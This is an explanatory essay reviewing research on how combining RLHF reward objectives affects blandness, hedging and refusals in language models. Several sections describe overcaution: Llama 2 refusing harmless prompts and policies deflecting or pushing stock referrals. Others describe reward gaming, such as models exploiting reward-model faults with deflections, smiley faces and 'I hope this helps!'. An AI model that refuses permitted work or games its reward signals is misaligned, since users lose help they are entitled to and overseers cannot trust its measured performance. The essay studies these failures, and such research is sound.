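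People may also be happy with several answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether answers to questions about local life were acceptable, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 questions. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers won a majority. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, though, and accepting that share at random would have produced about the same result, 80%. Even so, the finding shows that choosing a single winner often leaves out answers that most people would accept.

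Real reward models reflect disagreement among raters less accurately than the theory assumes. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority's choices in the first dataset. It gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning on pairs where raters agreed, and 80% on pairs that divided them. Training on every individual vote reduced both figures to about 67%, but still did not separate the two kinds of pair. An 80% chance corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4, much larger than the 0.30 in the Napoleon example. With a gap that large and β = 0.1, the language model will almost always give the higher-scoring answer, which may not be the one with the highest Borda count.

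The raters' judgments in *Artificial Hivemind* showed a similar weakness, as did *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024). For *Beyond the Binary*, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on questions with one correct answer, but at 0.57 on questions with several. Its average error was 16 percentage points on questions with one correct answer and 26 on the others.

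### What the average user loses

An answer with a high Borda count can still be a poor choice for users as a whole. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by dividing the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve by the average satisfaction the trained policy achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio "distortion". Each user scores answers from 0 to 1, and a number k (β in the paper) sets how reliably users pick the answer they score higher. At k = 5, a user who scores one answer 1 and another 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

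They construct a case in which a few people love one answer and everyone else mildly prefers the alternatives. With k = 5, suppose 10% of users score one answer 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining 90% score that answer 0 and each of the others about 0.044. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the data look as though nobody has a preference. But the loved answer averages 0.10 and the others about 0.04. No training method can identify the loved answer from one comparison per user, however many users there are. This is good theoretical support for the idea that pooled comparisons undervalue distinctive answers.

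Asking each person for two comparisons may solve this information problem. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under certain assumptions, two are enough to distinguish a population of indifferent people from one that is deeply split.

RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable loss. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at least about k when k is large, even with no limit on how far the model can diverge from the starting model. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparisons. Its distortion is about k ÷ 2, the best possible.

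*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model gives. In the case Gölz and colleagues used, most comparisons involved an answer that the starting model almost never produced. If the two sets of answers have the same distribution and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers who collect comparisons between the starting model's own answers should therefore avoid the worst losses. The unavoidable loss remains, so a few enthusiasts can still lose out to many lukewarm users.

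All these results compare RLHF with the best single policy for everyone. If a model knew which users admired Napoleon, it could give each user an answer worth 5 instead of a survey worth 4. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present a method that adapts one policy to overlapping groups of users, and test it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice would have been 28% better than Nash learning's result, but only 8% better than the new method's. Adapting to political opinions is riskier than adapting to coffee preferences because it can reinforce what people already believe.

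### Compromises, majorities and small followings

The safe answer wins only when raters are fairly evenly split. The next table varies the share of admirers in the first Napoleon example, where raters score their favourite answer 5. It assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that β is 0.1.

| Admirers among the raters | Balanced survey | Rousing yes | Scathing no |
|---|---|---|---|
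| 50% | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 73% | 27% | under 1% |
| 70% | 25% | 75% | under 1% |
| 80% | 3% | 97% | under 1% |

The survey stays ahead until about 65% of the raters are admirers. Above that share, the same averaging and the same β produce a model that almost always praises Napoleon. Its answers would be one-sided and repetitive, but not hedged. A majority's favourite is bland only if the majority likes bland answers. In that case pooling isn't the cause, because a single rater with the majority's taste would have produced the same model.

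Literary style may be the hardest case, because readers' tastes divide into many small groups. Suppose there are ten distinctive styles, each with a following of 10% of readers. Followers score their style 5, other readers score it 2, and everyone scores a plain, competent style 4. The plain style wins 82% of its comparisons with any distinctive style, and at β = 0.1 it makes up practically all of the output.

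The plain style would still win 79% of its contests if fans were more enthusiastic and scored their favourite style 30, because nine readers in ten would usually pick the plain style. But each distinctive style would then have an average score of 4.8, above the plain style's 4. Pooling would therefore produce generic prose that is worse for readers on average, even with only one goal and no errors in the data. A developer could see how much this matters in practice by training one model on the choices of like-minded readers and another on a mixed group's choices, then comparing their prose.

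## What happens when rewards are combined differently

If combining objectives makes answers bland, changing the rule for combining them should change how bland the answers are. Researchers have tried many rules, mostly for combining helpfulness and harmlessness. They usually report rewards and win rates, so the evidence about blandness comes largely from sample answers, passing remarks and a few counts of stock phrases.

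### A switch and a moving weight

For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The policy received the safety score if the prompt looked risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Refusals of risky-looking prompts were therefore not penalized for being unhelpful.

Llama 2 soon became known for refusing harmless requests. In Meta's own tests, the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sounded alarming rose from 15% to 27% as the team added safety data, but its refusal rate on ordinary prompts never exceeded 0.05%. As at Anthropic, the model's unnecessary refusals were mainly responses to prompts it misread, even though the switch between rewards meant the policy never had to balance helpfulness and safety on a risky prompt.

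Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used both goals on every prompt but let the weight change during training. Raters compared the same pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. A cost model learned to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. Training then maximised

average helpfulness − λ × average cost

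where λ grows while the average cost is above a limit and shrinks once it is below. The pressure to be harmless therefore eases when the policy is harmless enough, which should prevent the over-optimisation that Anthropic saw in its early policies.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Three rounds of training cut its share of harmful answers from 53% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the final model much more helpful. The researchers then tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but with GPT-4 as the judge, they still improved the model less than the weight that changed during training.

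Once the changing weight λ settles, the policy is maximising an ordinary weighted sum. A developer who had fixed λ at that value from the start would have had the same best policy, so the advantage of adjusting it probably comes from finding a good value or from the way λ changes during training.

A limit on the average doesn't favour compromises either. In the earlier example, a bold answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, a cautious one scores 3 and 9, and a weak middle answer scores 5 on both. Suppose harmlessness has to average at least 5. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a policy can give the bold answer two thirds of the time and the cautious one otherwise. It then averages 5 for harmlessness and 7 for helpfulness, which beats always giving the middle answer. A limit on each answer would exclude the bold one and leave the middle answer as the most helpful. Dai and colleagues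 first wrote their objective that way, but relaxed it because they could not easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer.

The paper's main results don't include counts of refusals, hedges or repeated answers, though the higher helpfulness ratings make mass refusal unlikely. Raters agreed more often when they judged the goals separately (69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety) than when they gave one overall preference (62%). Some disagreement between raters may therefore come from people weighing the same goals differently.

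### Rewarding answers that are good on both

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change each reward before adding, so that a high score on one goal no longer makes up so easily for a low score on another. They call an answer good on a goal if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is

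1 ÷ (1 + exp(reference reward − reward))

and the transformed reward is the logarithm of that probability. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. If the judgments on the two goals are independent for a given answer, the sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both.

In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two goals. Another has a 45% chance on the first goal and a 99% chance on the second. Both answers have the same plain sum of rewards, but the first has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of beating the reference on both goals, while the second has about a 45% chance. At β = 1, training on the transformed rewards raises the first answer's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 1.8.

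This rule fits the popular idea of a balanced answer much better than a weighted sum does, so it tests more directly whether balancing makes models bland. The next table shows the share of the middle answer when the rule is applied to the three-answer example at β = 1, with all answers equally likely at the start. The middle answer scores 5 on both goals in the weak version and 7 in the strong one.

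| Rule | Weak middle answer | Strong middle answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6% | 79% |
| Good on both, reference score 5 | 52% | 77% |
| Good on both, reference score 9 | 12% | 85% |

With a reference of 5, the weak middle answer goes from rare to most common. Raising the reference to 9 makes it rare again, because the transformed reward is nearly a straight line below the reference, so the rule works much like a plain sum. Choosing the reference is therefore another way to set the balance between goals.

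Wang and colleagues tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums and counted how often an answer beat the starting model's typical answer on both goals. The new rule's answers did so more often, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 answers. Its answers also tended to have similar scores on the two goals, while the weighted sum's answers often scored much higher on one than the other.

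The rule therefore produced more compromises, as the mathematics suggests. The researchers did not count stock phrases or measure variety in the models they trained on both goals, so it is unknown whether readers would have found the compromises bland.

### Stock advice from a single reward

Counts of stock phrases in models trained on one goal showed that policies trained only for harmlessness often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist, while policies trained only for helpfulness tended to write lists. As the harmlessness policy moved further from its starting model, it began to give similar answers to different questions. At a distance of about 14 nats, software that groups texts by topic found one dominant theme, advice to talk to some kind of professional.

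Anthropic's early RLHF models, which were trained on two objectives, also tended to refer people to outside help. Here, training on a single objective produced the same habit and made answers to different questions more alike. The count of referrals is rough because it includes any answer that mentions one of seven words, such as "therapist" or "police", even when seeing a doctor is the right advice.

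Transforming the reward made both habits much less common. A plain reward keeps rising with improvements that no reader would notice. If one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance, training on the plain reward at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference, so a policy gains little from giving answers much more cautious than a refusal.

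The method that favours compromises when there are two goals therefore reduces stock advice when there is one. It probably has both effects in a model trained on two goals, and they could affect blandness in opposite ways, making answers more middling but reducing stock phrases. Counting the same seven words in the two-goal models would be an easy first step in testing this.

### Diminishing returns, and a warning about noise

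In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrowed a similar curve from economics, where each extra loaf of bread is worth less to someone who already has plenty. Their transformed reward grows only with the logarithm of the original above a threshold, and each point of shortfall below the threshold counts double. They transformed the harmlessness reward this way, added the untransformed helpfulness reward, and trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum.

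An AI judge compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The researchers then kept the logarithm but removed the double penalty. This version won only 7% of the untied comparisons on helpfulness, which they attributed to "very pronounced punting behavior", meaning that the model kept deflecting questions. The goals, data and starting model were the same, so the formula seems to have determined whether the model answered questions or deflected them.

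However, the paper's appendix reports two runs whose settings amount to adding a constant to the helpfulness reward, which cannot change the best policy. Against the model trained on the plain sum, one of these models won 47% of the untied harmlessness comparisons and the other won 75%. Chance differences between training runs could therefore account for much of the main result. The same two models won 57% and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons, so the fall to 7% is harder to attribute to chance.

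In one sample, the model trained on the plain sum was asked for beginner's tips on mindfulness and stress relief. Its answer was a statement that it did not understand, an offer to help and a smiley face. Maura-Rivero and colleagues noticed that their models' deflections raised the harmlessness score, while smiley faces and phrases such as "I hope this helps!" raised the helpfulness score.

Combining goals could make prose generic in this way even if the policy doesn't compromise between them, because it learns a shortcut from each reward. Adding a third reward might add a third shortcut. But each shortcut exploits a fault in one reward model, and Wang and colleagues' single-goal policies learned such shortcuts too. The transformed model's answer did at least address the question, although its advice ("You can have stress without feeling stressed") is not memorable.

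### Putting rewards on the same scale

Lambert worries that style has trouble standing out among many rewards. This may be partly because the rewards are scored on different scales. If helpfulness scores range from 0 to 10 and style scores from 0 to 1, a plain sum mostly reflects helpfulness. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, points out that the reward with the most variation can dominate a sum even when the developer gives the others substantial weights.

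GDPO, the NVIDIA method, deals with this by rescaling each reward separately before adding them together. Within a group of answers to the same prompt, it subtracts each reward's average and divides by its standard deviation. The usual procedure adds the rewards first and then rescales the totals. The table below compares the two methods on three invented answers. Its last two columns show how strongly training encourages each answer, before GDPO's final rescaling across the whole batch.

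| Answer | Helpfulness | Style | Add, then rescale | Rescale, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 | 0.1 | −1.04 | −2 |
| Vivid | 4 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Plain | 6 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 |

Adding the rewards before rescaling them reinforces the plain answer ten times as strongly as the vivid one, while rescaling them first reinforces both equally. The vivid answer therefore has a much better chance with the second method, even though the goals are the same.

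The order of adding and normalizing matters even when the rewards already have the same scale. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that adding first discards information about how each answer trades one goal against another, because only the totals affect training. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two answers are marked pass or fail on two tests, and one answer fails both. GDPO encourages the other answer twice as strongly if it passes both tests as if it passes only one, while the usual method encourages it equally in both cases.

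Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. On competition problems, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than the usual method's, and it kept more of the answers short. They also tested it on programming and the use of software tools. None of these tasks rewards good prose, so we can only infer whether GDPO would help with style. It could also do harm. If a group's style scores differ only through random error, rescaling gives those errors as much influence as real differences in helpfulness.

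Changing the scale did not stop models from concentrating on easy goals. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues recommend making an easy reward conditional on a hard one, so that a model earns the reward for brevity, for example, only if its answer is also correct. This worked better than giving the harder goal a larger weight. A developer could similarly reward tidiness only when the writing is good, if a reward model could recognise good writing.

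### Letting people choose the weights

Other methods avoid settling on one compromise for everyone. In rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer trains a separate copy of one model for each reward, then averages the copies' parameters. Changing each copy's share of the average changes the balance between goals without more training. The averaged network usually works because the copies share a starting point.

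Jang and colleagues used the same idea for personalized soups. They trained separate models for opposing preferences, such as simple or expert language, short or detailed answers, and a friendly, witty manner or an unfriendly one. A user who wants a short, witty answer in expert language gets an average of the three matching models. Multi-objective online DPO instead trains a single model on many weightings of the objectives and puts each weighting in the prompt, so the model learns to follow it.

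These methods show that combining rewards need not fix a single style. However, their results mostly measure how well a model follows the chosen weights, not whether its answers are bland. In the painkiller example, a user could change the weights so that the model goes from almost always refusing to almost always answering. In the three-answer example, a user could avoid the strong middle answer only by giving one goal more than two thirds of the weight.

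The best policy for a given set of reward weights is the same whether the developer or the user picks them. A user who chose equal weights would get the same hedged answers as from a model trained with equal weights, apart from any errors that averaging the parameters introduces. If β is low, a user who asks for ten jokes at the same setting may also get the same joke each time.

### From refusals to partial answers

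The largest published test of a changed rule in a commercial assistant comes from OpenAI. Before GPT-5, the company trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a replacement that judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model scores the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores its safety from 0 to 1, and the policy's reward is

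helpfulness × safety

An answer needs both to score well. The next table applies this to the question of how much of a painkiller is dangerous. It uses invented scores and, for comparison, includes a weighted sum that favours safety.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| General guidance | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
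| Blank refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

Adding the scores ranks the blank refusal narrowly first, while multiplying them ranks it last. OpenAI also changed what counts as helpful, so an answer can now score high by explaining why it can't comply and offering a useful alternative. Anthropic's red-team workers in 2022 seldom had such an answer to choose. OpenAI's companion post, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, describes the method as the successor to Rule-Based Rewards, which the company developed for GPT-4 to trade off helpfulness against safety.

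Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and an AI grader scored the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. On malicious prompts, the new training method raised the average helpfulness score by more than a point, while safety stayed about the same. It also made answers to innocent and ambiguous prompts slightly more helpful, and answers to ambiguous prompts safer.

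People judged the two versions on a further 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the new version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old version's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the new answers and 87% of the old ones as safe. When asked which answer better balanced the two goals, they again tended to choose the new version. So a rule that favours compromises can produce answers that people like better than refusals.

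This is good evidence that combining goals does not have to make a model evasive. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from multiplying the rewards, because the new version also learned from different example answers, including partial answers and explained refusals. The main results don't include a separate refusal rate, but blank refusals get the grader's lowest score, so a higher average suggests there were fewer of them.

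The scale is less informative about other kinds of blandness. A blank refusal scores 1, and an answer that offers only safety education or general advice on well-being scores 2. A model could therefore gain a point by replacing "I can't help with that" with a paragraph of stock advice that many readers would find just as bland.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small firework charge from a distance. The older model o3 works out the numbers. GPT-5 declines to give them, recommends fireworks regulations and manufacturers' data sheets, and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. OpenAI considers GPT-5's answer better because the request might come from someone building a bomb. That answer is also more generic, because of a real conflict between goals. The view that combining objectives makes models bland seems strongest for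 requests like this one, where every specific answer carries some risk.

### Making blandness a fault

Developers can also treat excessive caution as a failure. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith ask that Claude's help not be "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", and state that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. The faults they list include answers made vague by unneeded caution, needless caveats, unrequested moral lectures, and refusals based on unlikely harms.

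They also suggest imagining two journalists, one writing about the harm that AI assistants do and the other about how preachy and paternalistic the assistants are. A good answer would give neither of them a story. This adds a goal, since the model now has to avoid needless caution as well as harm. The added goal is meant to make answers less bland, so it would fail if every extra goal made them blander.

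Anthropic's 2022 policies and Wang and colleagues' harmlessness models had learned to recommend professional help. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith warn that a model trained always to do this on emotional topics might come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They expect even narrow training to have broad effects of this kind, so a small rule could make a model cautious in unrelated conversations.

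On contested political questions such as abortion, though, Anthropic wants Claude by default to discuss the arguments without giving its own opinion. A reader may find such an answer bland, but the company chose this behavior deliberately, and removing the other goals would not change it.

The constitution is a statement of aims and includes no measurements of how often Claude hedges. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is difficult and the model may not live up to the document. They also expect conflicts between the main priorities to be rare, because most conversations are about everyday work such as coding and writing. If so, a conflict between safety and helpfulness cannot explain why a model writes a dull wedding speech.

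Anthropic has also trained for character directly since Claude 3 in 2024. It says the model writes messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, writes several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they show the trait. A preference model then learns from the rankings. Anthropic considered giving Claude middle-of-the-road opinions, but thought these would still commit it to a single view of the world.

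In 2025 Maiya, Lambert and colleagues published an open version of character training. They gave three open models eleven personas, including a humorous one and a malevolent one, with little effect on the models' scores on standard ability tests. Preference training can evidently produce a strong voice when developers aim for one. The result supports Lambert's suggestion that models should get a personality during their later training. However, a single persona would not make a model's answers more varied.

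### Training models to write

A few developers have made good prose the main goal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the creative writing of an unreleased model and posted its short story about AI and grief. The story divided opinion, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. A reviewer at Every had tired of AI prose that repeats the same habits, such as grouping things in threes and ending a paragraph with a short sentence about why it matters. The reviewer found that a new lab's model broke up this pattern but didn't necessarily write better.

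Kannike (2026) reports a similar result in more detail in *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*. Kannike wrote a program that counts habits typical of AI prose, such as em dashes, rhetorical questions and words like "delve", and gives a weighted score per 1,000 words. Human writing usually scores under 15. The small model Qwen3-4B averaged 121 on 40 test prompts, and training on 161 answers reduced this to 12.5. The retrained model still correctly answered all 30 factual questions in a separate test.

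Kannike writes that its voice is "plain to the point of flat". An earlier version had an even better score, 9.9, but its opinion pieces contained no opinions, it invented studies, and it repeatedly joined its sentences with "which". Kannike fixed this by also checking whether each answer did what the prompt asked. Adding this second requirement improved writing that pursuing a single measure of style had made worse.

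This is one person's experiment on a small model, with a home-made detector, but over-optimisation should also produce this pattern. The experiment also shows why removing familiar habits is not enough, since the program can penalise "delve" but cannot detect whether an essay makes a worthwhile point.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here measures how blandness changes when the number of goals varies but the data, starting model and divergence stay fixed. Chehbouni and colleagues came close for evasiveness. They trained the same models with one goal and with two and counted refusals, but the second goal had its own, very poor data, and they did not compare the models at equal divergence. Lu and Jiang compared training on one reward with training on several, but they measured accuracy and other scores, not prose quality.

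Wang and colleagues did most of what is needed to test whether combining goals makes models bland. They used the same starting model for one goal and for two, and varied the divergence, but they counted stock phrases only in the single-goal models. They also trained the two-goal models on helpfulness prompts alone, whereas they trained each single-goal model on prompts for its own goal.

Dai and colleagues' data would suit a proper test, because raters judged the same pairs of answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer could train four copies of one model on the same prompts: one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness, one for a weighted sum of the two, and one for being good on both. A fifth copy could be trained on the sum of two different helpfulness reward models, to separate the effect of having two rewards from the effect of a conflict between them.

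The developer would compare the copies at the same divergence, counting refusals of safe requests and noncommittal answers to contested questions. Sampling each prompt many times would show how much variety each copy had lost, and readers who didn't know which copy wrote each answer could judge the style. If balancing goals causes hedging, both copies trained on conflicting goals should hedge more than either single-goal copy, and the one trained to do well on both should probably hedge the most. If optimisation causes the sameness, all five should lose variety, including the copies trained on a single goal.
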